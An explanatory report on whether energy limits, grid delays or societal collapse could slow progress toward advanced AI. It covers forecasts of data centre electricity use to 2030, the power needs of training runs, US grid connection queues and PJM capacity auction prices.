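# Could societal collapse or shortages of power and water hold AI back before advanced AI arrives?

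## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

Some people think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive much later than its developers expect, or never, because power or water will run short, other users will get it first, or the society that AI depends on will break down. Advanced AI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work of skilled people, including research on AI itself. Many writers call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they differ on how capable it must be. People who doubt that it will arrive on time point to the growing demand from data centres, the large buildings full of computer chips where AI runs. The chips draw electricity day and night and turn it into heat, and many data centres evaporate water to get rid of that heat. AI companies keep building more and larger data centres because they want more compute, the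 amount of calculation available for building and running AI.

### Three versions of the claim

In the collapse version, industrial society declines or breaks down before anyone builds advanced AI. People have made this case mostly on internet forums. In July 2025, a first-time poster on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, asked in *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed* whether a decline in energy could delay or end the development of AI. The poster was worried about oil, because even a data centre with its own nuclear reactor depends on it to mine, process and ship materials, and some analysts think the oil that is cheap to extract is running out. *Dueling Lines*, a post on the discussion site The Motte, starts from birth rates instead. It describes a chain of events in which populations age, workforces shrink, world trade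 breaks up, and no single country can then make enough chips and electricity for AGI. *The great energy descent (short version)*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that fossil fuels will peak, renewables and nuclear power will grow too slowly to replace them, and a long recession will follow. It suggests that a lower risk of extinction from AGI is one possible consolation.

In the contest version, society holds together, but AI loses out to households, farms and factories, which want the same electricity and water and which politicians listen to. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, begins with a homeowner who blames AI for her energy bill. She may be right even before there is a shortage. In some regions, utilities pay generators a reservation fee that depends on forecasts of future demand, according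 to *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (ITIF, 2026), a paper from a Washington think tank. Expected AI data centres can then raise household bills before anyone builds them. Where generators earn money only for the electricity they deliver, the same growth causes no such jump. Political opposition can therefore begin well before electricity runs short, and its strength depends partly on market rules.

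The grid version of the claim is that power lines, transformers and power stations take too long to build, even when fuel is plentiful and buyers are willing to pay. It doesn't depend on societal decline or local opposition. AI companies make this argument, and Ostrovsky mentions their warning that the United States could lose the AI race to China because of energy. The warning also helps companies that want faster permits, which is a reason to check it but not to dismiss it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a grid that takes longer than that to add supply will fall behind them.

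### A race between two dates

Each version of the claim depends on whether the limit starts to hold AI back before someone builds advanced AI. If the limit comes second, the claim is false, though the limit may still do great harm. The Motte writer likewise says that everything depends on "which of these lines hits a particular inflection point first". A user of the forecasting site Metaculus also proposed a deadline. Metaculus' *What is the probability AGI development will be slowed or stopped* concerns a decline before 2040 in net energy, which is the energy left after subtracting the energy spent on getting it.

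The two dates also affect each other, so estimating them separately and comparing them is not enough. A shortage that slows the growth of compute delays advanced AI, which gives every other limit more time to take effect. Growth in AI brings the power limit closer. The Motte writer expects AGI, if it comes first, to solve almost any economic problem that an ageing population causes, in which case the collapse would never happen.

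For a limit to win the race, four things have to be true:

1. The limit is real. A rise in price that sends people to a substitute does not count, and neither does a forecast of scarcity that fails to come true.
2. It binds AI in particular. Oil shows the difficulty here. One of the replies on LessWrong pointed out that oil is mainly a transport fuel and rarely makes electricity, so a data centre that already exists could keep running through an oil shortage that stops the lorries outside.
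3. Money and engineering cannot get round it. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, was planned to start on gas turbines of its own and connect to the grid later.
4. It binds in time, which means before advanced AI and not just at some point this century.

Each version of the claim has a different weak point. If world trade collapsed, no AI company could solve the problem with money, so people who predict collapse can easily meet the condition about money. They still have to show that the collapse is coming soon. Grid delays are already happening, but the condition about money is harder to meet because the affected companies are among the richest in the world and can build their own power plants. People who expect competition for power and water to hold AI back have to show that households and farms would win against these rich companies nearly everywhere, since a company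 that fails in one county can try the next.

### How a data centre turns power into AI

Most of the work happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Engineers pack these chips tightly into cabinets called racks so that the chips can exchange data quickly. One standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That is enough for about 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

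Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space. Instead, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a loop of water. The building then releases the heat outdoors through a cooling tower, where some water evaporates and takes the heat with it, or through air-cooled chillers, which work like a refrigerator and let the site reuse much more of its water. All this uses electricity. The 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment but 20.4 gigawatts in total, so cooling and other overheads add about 30%.

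A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. One large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Energy is the total amount used over time. A site that drew one gigawatt continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), close to Seattle's yearly consumption. Epoch AI estimates that data centres average 60 to 80% of their capacity, so a one-gigawatt site would use between 5.3 and 7 TWh a year.

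A grid can have plenty of energy over the year and still lack power on the hottest afternoon in August, and these two shortages call for different remedies. If power is short only at peak hours, a data centre can offer to cut its demand at those times, but this doesn't help when energy is short all year. Epoch AI describes deals in which a site makes deep cuts for 1 to 5% of the time, or roughly 90 to 440 hours a year, and in return gets power that the supplier would not otherwise have offered.

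Data centres use their power for both training and inference. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and it uses thousands of chips at once. xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* forecasts that inference will take more than half of all AI compute by 2030. A company that is short of power can therefore protect its next training run by serving fewer customers, though it gives up revenue. Cutting inference may also slow the company's own research, because researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents, which are programs that use inference to carry out tasks by themselves.

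Compute matters to progress because it lets developers train bigger models for longer and try out more ideas. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading models grows about fivefold a year. Power has grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power record for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the growth in compute comes from sources other than added power, such as longer training runs and chips that do more calculation per watt.

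### Slower growth, a halt, or a loss

A shortage can do three different things to compute, and people who argue about this often fail to distinguish them. The LessWrong poster asked about AI being "delayed or ended" by energy decline, and the proposed Metaculus question covers development being "slowed or stopped". A yes to either question could mean a six-month delay or the end of AI development.

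The mildest outcome is that training compute grows more slowly. Suppose that advanced AI needed a hundred times the compute of today's largest training runs (the number is only for illustration). Developers would get there in a little under three years if compute grew fivefold each year, and in about five years if it grew two and a half times each year. In this example, halving the growth factor delays advanced AI by about two years, which matters a great deal to a company or a government but does not prevent advanced AI from arriving.

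A halt is more serious, but it too would leave room for some progress. If the power supply to data centres stopped growing tomorrow, their owners could still get more compute from it by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. If compute stopped growing, researchers could still find better training methods. Progress would slow, perhaps by a lot, but a halt would have to last a long time to end it.

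Loss of existing capacity means that chips which work today stop running and stay off. War, long-term rationing, or the breakdown of the industries that make replacement parts could cause this. A slow grid could not, because a queue for new connections doesn't affect a data centre that is already running. Competition for power might force cuts, but a cut of a few hours on a hot day doesn't permanently reduce capacity. Of the three versions, only collapse leads naturally to a large and lasting loss, so only it gives much support to the prediction that advanced AI will never come.

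### How long the race has left to run

As of late 2026, AI has not reached the threshold, though it is getting close on some kinds of work. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It found a substantial improvement on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision. For now, people set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

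Working without human intervention, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. At Anthropic, METR measured improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. However, this was not a controlled experiment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

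Judgment and reliability lag behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. AI agents are improving quickly on paid freelance projects, though from a low base. When the Remote Labor Index, a test built from such projects, came out in October 2025, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. The figure had reached 15.8% by the time the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

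The widest disagreement is over time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report from their own daily work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation for September 2026 gives 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the real horizons at about twelve and nine minutes. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, and when Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that benchmark measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use.

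So nobody can say with confidence how long advanced AI will take to arrive, and which limits deserve attention depends on the timing. If OpenAI meets its target for March 2028, it will do so largely with data centres that already exist or are under construction, because a large site started in December 2026 may not open before then. To hold AI back in that case, a limit would have to affect those sites soon. If judgment turns out to be the hard part and takes another twenty years, slow processes such as oil depletion and falling birth rates would have time to matter.

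## How much electricity does AI use, and how much will it need by 2030?

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption that year at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. Much of their electricity went to work other than AI, such as storing files, streaming video and running company software. AI's share is harder to estimate because technology companies disclose little about how much electricity their AI uses.

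### AI's share today

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025, roughly what New York State uses at its peak. Running at full capacity for a year, they would use 263 TWh (30 GW × 8,760 hours). Data centres average 60 to 80% of capacity, which would lower the figure to between 158 and 210 TWh. Actual consumption in 2025 was lower still, because capacity grew throughout the year and these figures apply the year-end level to all twelve months.

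The IEA's growth rates offer a rough check. In 2025, electricity use grew 17%, or about 70 TWh, across all data centres and 50% at AI-focused ones. If AI-focused centres had caused the entire increase, their use would have risen from about 140 to 210 TWh. Use by other data centres presumably grew a little too, so 210 TWh is a ceiling. A range of 100 to 200 TWh looks right for AI in 2025, which is less than 1% of the world's electricity.

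Data centres are clustered, though, so their share of electricity use is well above the world average in some places. In the United States, they already used 4.7% of electricity in 2024.

### The world in 2030

The IEA projected in April 2026 that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand, and that consumption by AI-focused centres will triple over the five years to 2030. The agency's annual World Energy Outlook, published in November, puts the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The difference between the two figures is small for a forecast of this kind.

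Doubling from 485 to 950 TWh in five years would be a slowdown, since it takes growth of about 14% a year, against 17% in 2025. For AI-focused centres, tripling takes about 25% a year, half their growth rate in 2025. Slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explain that shortages of energy equipment and chip components are holding construction back, which has kept the outlook close to the previous year's. The shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need will probably last until at least the end of 2027.

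The IEA's central figure is therefore partly a forecast of supply, and AI companies' plans suggest they would use more electricity if they could get it. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, about as much as Britain uses at its peak, according to *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), an account of the Outlook on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Developers will not build all of these projects.

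### Counting chips instead

In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, forecast electricity use from the number of chips that companies are likely to buy and how much power those chips will draw. Their central estimate is that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024.

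These estimates of AI's electricity use start with shipments of accelerators, which include GPUs and the custom chips that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves. Suppliers shipped about seven million accelerators in 2024, and the market research firm IDC expects 19 million in 2030. These forecasts change a lot. IDC has cut its 2030 shipment figures by as much as half while raising its revenue forecast, because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips.

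Shipments then have to become a stock of working machines:

*installed this year = installed last year + shipped this year − retired this year*

Smith and colleagues assume AI servers last exactly five years, so those running in 2030 arrive from 2026 onwards. Almost the whole AI part of their forecast therefore depends on sales that hadn't happened when they collected their data.

Each server gets a rated power, the most it can draw according to its manufacturer. Real servers spend much of their time doing less, so the next step is an average:

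*average power = (power at work × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))*

Utilisation is the work a server does over the year as a share of its maximum. Smith and colleagues put it at 80% for training. For inference, they put it at only 20% by 2030, because a company needs enough servers for the busiest hour and many sit idle the rest of the time. An idle AI server still draws about 20% of its rated power. If we assume for simplicity that a server rated at 10 kilowatts draws all 10 when working, it would average 8.4 kilowatts for training and 3.6 for inference.

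The last steps are to multiply this by the hours in a year and add cooling and electrical losses. In centres that serve AI, these add about 14% to the electricity the computing equipment uses. The overhead in Epoch AI's database is much higher, at 30%, probably because Epoch AI measures capacity. Owners size their cooling for the hottest day of the year but need less on most days.

Smith and colleagues then changed the doubtful assumptions and ran the model again.

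| Change to the central case | US data centres in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 | – |
| 15% fewer accelerators installed | 578 | −10.8% |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 | +2.4% |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 | −9.1% |
| Inference servers busier, and AI servers draw more when idle | 782 | +20.6% |
| All the low assumptions together | 521 | −19.6% |
| All the high assumptions together | 843 | +29.9% |

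The most important assumption, how much power inference servers draw on average, is also one of the least certain. Raising both idle power and inference utilisation from 20% to 30% increases the 10-kilowatt inference server's average draw from 3.6 to 5.1 kilowatts. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power might reach 50% in commercial AI centres, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported the original 20%. Some laboratory measurements support the idle figure, but there is almost no public data on how busy inference servers are.

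This uncertainty matters less for the grid than it seems, because a busier server uses more energy over the year but needs the same size of grid connection. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres will need 148 GW of grid connections in 2030, whether inference servers are busy or not. Their estimate assumes that data centres draw, on average, about half of the power they have requested. Buying fewer chips would reduce both annual energy use and the grid connections needed.

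Smith and colleagues state that the model has no limit on grid power. It does limit the number of chips, since IDC's forecasts reflect how much silicon the factories can produce, but it assumes that every chip shipped will have a place to plug in and enough electricity to run. The 649 TWh figure therefore estimates what the United States would use if power were not an obstacle, and it can't show whether that power will be available.

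### Do the American and world forecasts fit together?

Smith and colleagues' central case for US data centres does not fit very well with the IEA's April projection for the world. Their growth rate for 2025 implies that US data centres used about 234 TWh that year, so their central case adds some 415 TWh by 2030. The IEA's projection adds only 465 TWh for the entire world. If both were right, electricity use by data centres outside the US, including those in China, would grow by about 50 TWh in five years, or less than 4% a year, which is hard to believe.

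In 2025, the IEA projected that the United States would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Replacing that figure with 649 TWh would raise the world total to nearly 1,170 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different expectations about chip shipments, since the two methods are otherwise broadly similar and their chip data is newer. Part of the gap may also come from an error in the higher US estimate. IDC does not break down custom chips by country, so the central case places all of them in the United States, although Google runs some of its chips in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The IEA's allowance for bottlenecks probably explains some of the rest.

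The forecasts are compatible near the bottom of Smith and colleagues' range. At 521 TWh, the United States would account for about 60% of the world's growth, which is high but not implausible.

Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) at EPRI, a research institute that serves the electricity industry, estimated demand by counting data centres rather than chips. *Powering Intelligence 2026* gives low, medium and high scenarios based on the data centres that are operating, under construction or announced in each state. It projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. That range looks close to Smith and colleagues' 9.5% to 15.3%.

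The two estimates are less close than they look, because the two teams divide by different totals. EPRI's range is about 390 to 800 TWh, which implies total US electricity use of between 4,300 and 4,700 TWh. Smith and colleagues use a total of about 5,500 TWh from NERC, which oversees the North American grid's reliability. US demand would have to grow by about 5% a year from 2024 to reach that total, while the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts close to 2%. On EPRI's smaller total, 649 TWh would be about 14% of US electricity, not the 11.8% that Smith and colleagues report. Each percentage depends on two forecasts, and here the forecast of total US electricity use is at least as shaky as the other.

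Serious forecasts of how much electricity US data centres will use in 2030 range from about 400 to 800 TWh. Even the low end is about twice what they used in 2024.

### The largest training runs

National electricity totals matter for power stations and household bills. The power needed for a single training run may matter more for when advanced AI arrives, because a developer has to bring a great deal of power to one site, or to a few sites with fast links between them.

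The power that a run needs follows from three things. More compute takes more energy. More efficient chips do the same calculation with less. And a longer run spreads the energy over more days, so it needs less power at any moment:

*power = compute ÷ (calculations per unit of energy × length of the run)*

Growth in power per training run can be estimated the same way, by dividing growth in compute by growth in chip efficiency and run length. In *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper written with EPRI, Epoch AI found that training compute for leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year, the efficiency of leading chips by 40%, and the length of runs by 26% to 50%. Taking the middle of each range gives 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.38), or about 2.3-fold growth in power a year, close to the directly measured rate of 2.2-fold.

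Epoch AI expects the trend to hold or speed up a little. Many training runs already last more than 100 days, and much longer runs risk producing models that newer methods have already overtaken. If the length of runs grows by only 15% a year and nothing else changes, power has to grow about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's own range is 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The largest runs used just over 100 megawatts (a tenth of a gigawatt) when it made the forecast. At 2.2-fold growth a year, they would pass 5 GW after five years. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW.

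OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. A 4 GW run would need about 13 sites of that size, and a 16 GW run more than 50. All seven US Stargate sites together should pass 9 GW by 2029, but a 16 GW run would need more than their combined power.

The low end is achievable if construction keeps its pace. A site that matched Abilene's size in April 2026 and then doubled every ten months, as the single-site record has, would reach 4 GW in mid-2029 but 16 GW only around the start of 2031. A training run can also be split across sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

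Epoch AI acknowledges a weakness in the forecast. The upper range requires developers who refuse to train for longer to build bigger clusters, but they could settle for slower growth in compute instead. They may do so because a leading model could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, especially after 2030. Like the Berkeley model, the forecast leaves out most limits on supply, and Epoch AI says it is not certain that this much growth is feasible.

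The white paper describes more than 100 GW worldwide as plausible for AI as a whole by 2030, with more than half of it in the United States. Reaching 100 GW from 30 GW at the end of 2025 would take growth of about 27% a year, close to the 25% in the IEA's projection for AI-focused centres. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the two organisations use different methods and take different views of bottlenecks.

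### Forecasts that overshot

Forecasts of computing's electricity use have been badly wrong before. In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, requiring many more coal-fired power stations. Lovins (2025) recounts this as a warning in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Top officials believed the claim, and companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. In 2024, data centres used less than 5% of US electricity, and adding computers in homes and offices would not bring the share anywhere near half.

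Lovins, a veteran advocate of energy efficiency, thinks the same thing is happening again. US grid electricity use fell in 2023 and rose by only 2% in 2024, while forecasts rose sharply. He says that AI's efficiency roughly quadruples each year, that forecasters treat a few hotspots such as northern Virginia as a national trend, and that developers propose far more data centres than they will build. He warns that this could leave hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of power plants and lines with too few customers.

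His paper came out in May 2025, so we now have more than a year of evidence to compare it with. Electricity use by the world's data centres grew 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection. Using a model rather than meter readings, Smith and colleagues estimate US growth of 14% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by another 75% in 2026.

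Although definitions of AI differ, its share of data centres' electricity use has also clearly outgrown the estimates available to Lovins. He cites an estimate of 11% for 2025, and elsewhere in the same paper he says about a quarter. Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW, at 60% utilisation, comes to about a third of the 2025 total.

Lovins's forecast fits the world figures much better. He expected data centres to account for 5% to 10% of the growth in electricity use up to 2030. In 2025 they added about 70 TWh, or about 8% of the world's increase of a little over 800 TWh. World consumption will grow by roughly 1,100 TWh a year for the rest of the decade, according to another IEA forecast, reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. On the IEA's April figures, data centres would contribute about 93 TWh a year, or between 8% and 9% of that growth. Air conditioners,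 factories and electric cars account for more of it. These numbers make it hard to argue that AI will exhaust the world's electricity, though they don't rule out shortages in Virginia.

The record since 1999 doesn't show that forecasts always overshoot. US data centres used less electricity in 2024 than most of the range the Berkeley group published that December, but EPRI has just raised its range for 2030 by 60%. The coal industry was also guessing two decades ahead, while AI's growth over the next year or two depends largely on chips that customers have already ordered. IDC's forecasts become much less certain after that, so forecasts for 2030 could still be wrong in the way Lovins describes.

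The IEA notes that data centres now cost more than technology companies can pay from their own funds, so construction depends on how much investors think AI will earn. If investors lost confidence, electricity use would fall short of the forecasts and the power shortage would ease. AI might still slow down, but for lack of money. If the grid had been overbuilt, the next wave of developers could use the spare capacity.

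If US data centres use 450 TWh in 2030 instead of the forecast 649, the total alone won't show whether demand was overestimated or a lack of power held AI back. Idle chips and cheap electricity would suggest weak demand, while long waits for grid connections and warehouses full of chips with nowhere to plug them in would suggest a power shortage.

### Cheaper tasks, heavier use

The best argument that AI's electricity use won't become a problem is that AI is getting more efficient. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI answered every conventional internet search with simple text, it would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. AI's electricity use would not be a concern if chatbots answering short questions were its only use.

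But people also start asking AI to do more. Making a video, reasoning through a hard problem or having an agent do a job can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Suppose someone who used to ask a chatbot questions starts giving an agent tasks that each need a thousand times as much energy. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, each task will still use a hundred times as much energy after one year as a question used to. It will take three years to fall to the same level, and by then the person may want something that uses even more energy.

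In 2025, energy per task fell tenfold, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity. If both figures applied to everything those centres do, AI did about 15 times as much work as the year before. This estimate is crude, because a good part of the electricity goes to building models rather than serving customers. The major providers reported about three times as many active users and five times the revenue, so most of the increase would have to come from each user asking for more.

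Better chips account for only a small part of the efficiency gain. Their efficiency improves by about 40% a year, and the remaining factor of around seven comes from better software and better use of the hardware. A company that is short of power can apply software improvements to the chips it already has, whereas it has to buy and install more efficient chips.

More efficient chips don't save much electricity in training. Epoch AI estimated that AI power was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Customers don't decide how much computing is enough for the first two. A developer whose chips become 40% more efficient can train the same model with less power, but developers have consistently trained larger models instead, so power per training run doubled each year even as chips improved.

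AI's electricity use is shifting towards inference, however. Smith and colleagues assume that training's share of AI server power falls from about 35% in 2024 to 20% in 2030. They may count experiments differently from Epoch AI, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but such a shift would tie electricity demand more closely to what customers will pay for. The IEA thinks energy-intensive uses such as agents and video could push consumption above its current path after 2030, once manufacturers have caught up with orders for chips and electrical equipment.

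## How does the power grid limit new data centres?

A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts uses as much power as a city. It needs its own link to the high-voltage transmission network, which may need new equipment many kilometres away before it can carry the load. Planning and building the link and any upgrades often takes longer than building the data centre.

### From request to first power

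Suppose a developer wants 500 megawatts for a site in northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. The developer applies to the local utility. PJM runs the high-voltage grid there as part of a larger system that serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It has no connection queue (a list of projects waiting for study and approval) of its own for large users (PJM, 2026). PJM learns about the project when the utility adds it to a forecast of future demand.

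Engineers model the grid at its busiest hours with the new data centre added. If a line or transformer would overload, they list the upgrades needed and estimate the cost. The developer then decides whether to continue, as Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains. In a second study, engineers work out how to make the physical connection, and the developer gets a new estimate and another chance to withdraw. If it stays, it signs an agreement and the utility starts work.

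Each study assumes that the projects ahead in the queue will be built. If one of them drops out, the line it was going to pay for may not get built, and engineers have to redo every study that relied on that line. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the wind farm had started operating. Many grid operators now study projects in batches and split the costs among them, so one withdrawal disrupts the others less.

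The utility also has to build a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. Manufacturers make large transformers to order. In early 2025, the IEA put the wait for one at up to four years, and the wait for high-voltage cable at two to three years, almost twice as long as in 2021. The largest AI data centres take less than two years to build, so if nobody orders the transformer until there is a signed agreement, the building could be finished before it has power.

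The last step is energisation, when the utility switches on the grid connection, sometimes for only part of the power the data centre needs. When xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw just 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines.

Data centres in northern Virginia can wait as long as seven years for power, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is the worst case in the most crowded market, not a typical wait. There are better statistics for power stations, which go through a similar but separate process. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that American power projects that opened in 2025 had taken a median of five years from connection request to commercial operation. In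 2005, the median was under 20 months.

Studies and negotiations take up much of that time. For agreements signed in 2023, the median wait from request to signature was 34 months. A data centre has to wait for its own connection and may also have to wait while the power stations that will supply it get theirs.

### Energy, firm power and wires

People who say the grid is full may mean that it doesn't have enough energy over the year, enough reliable power at the busiest hours, or enough power lines to a particular place.

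The total amount of electricity available over a year is the least of these problems in the United States. Grid companies build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. Power stations could generate much more electricity over a year if customers wanted it outside those hours.

Firm power is supply that a grid operator can count on when demand is highest. Planners estimate it by discounting the capacity of each type of power station for the chance that it won't be available. CSIS lists the ratings that PJM uses: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. If a utility replaces a gigawatt of coal with a gigawatt of solar, its total capacity stays the same, but the firm capacity from that gigawatt falls from 840 to 130 megawatts.

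This has happened across the country. Total US generating capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW. When CSIS applied PJM's ratings to every region, it found that firm capacity had stagnated and might have fallen. The method is rough, since the sun shines more reliably in Arizona than in New Jersey, but the finding explains how the US could run short of power while it kept building power stations.

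Firm capacity could stay flat without doing much harm while demand was flat too. NERC now expects North America's summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW over ten years, according to Osmonbekov. That is 69% more growth than it projected a year earlier. If gas plants met all of that growth, at PJM's 78% rating, companies would have to build nearly 290 GW, or 29 GW a year. The United States has built faster than that before, adding over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005. But turbine manufacturers now have orders stretching past 2028, and CSIS expects that a project ordering equipment now would probably not open until 2030 or later.

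Transmission lines can limit new data centres even when power plants have capacity to spare. Surplus power in Iowa can't supply a data centre in Virginia if the lines between them are full. When lines are full, operators have to run expensive local plants while cheaper ones elsewhere sit idle. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost the United States $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before.

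A utility can turn down a data centre that it could supply on most days of the year, because it might run short of power on one freezing January morning or a single transformer might be too small. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably. A data centre may have to wait years for full service or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

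The distinction also affects which remedies work. New solar farms add energy but not much firm power. A new gas plant can provide firm power but may need a new transmission line before it can deliver any. Texas reduces the wait for grid upgrades by connecting power stations before the upgrades are finished, provided the stations switch off when the lines are full. This is a large part of why its connection queue moves faster than any other in the country.

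### What firm power costs in PJM

PJM holds auctions in advance to set the fee it pays power stations for promising to be available in a given year. At the latest price of $325 per megawatt per day, a plant with 1,000 megawatts of firm capacity earns about $119 million a year. For the year starting in June 2024, it would have earned less than $11 million.

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows how quickly the market tightened. The reserve margin in the table is the amount by which total capacity exceeds forecast peak demand. PJM sets its target margin so that supply should fall short of demand on no more than one day in ten years.

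| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve margin | Target | Total charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.9% | 18.6% | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 14.9% | 20.0% | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 14.7% | 20.0% | $16.4 billion |

The July 2026 auction, for 2028/29, left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement, after a shortfall of about 6,500 megawatts in the previous auction. Before these two auctions, PJM had never missed the requirement across its whole region (PJM, 2026). The gap looks larger partly because the target rose, but PJM would have missed even the old target of 17.7%.

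The head of PJM's independent market monitor told Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the charges in PJM's latest capacity auction (*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). Their share over the last four auctions was 46%. Some of this money pays for capacity to serve data centres that don't exist yet.

New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 megawatts in the July auction, even though high prices should encourage companies to build power stations. PJM's price cap could be part of the reason. When PJM ran the same bids without the cap, the price rose to about $555 and the total cost to $29.7 billion, but the auction bought only 77 more megawatts. PJM cautions that sellers might have bid differently without a cap, and it accepts that a cap can discourage investment. But PJM held the auction just 23 months before the delivery year, and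 a new power station typically needs five years, so no price could have brought in many new plants in time.

Faster connections would have helped more. Works in Progress reports that many gigawatts of renewable projects have sat in PJM's queue for five years or more. If PJM had connected 30% of them, the auction that cost $14.7 billion would have cost 63% less.

PJM could miss the target without blackouts, since it would still have 14.7% more capacity than its forecast peak, but the risk of running short would be greater. NERC found no high-risk regions for summer 2026, though analysts quoted in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) called this a reprieve rather than a fix.

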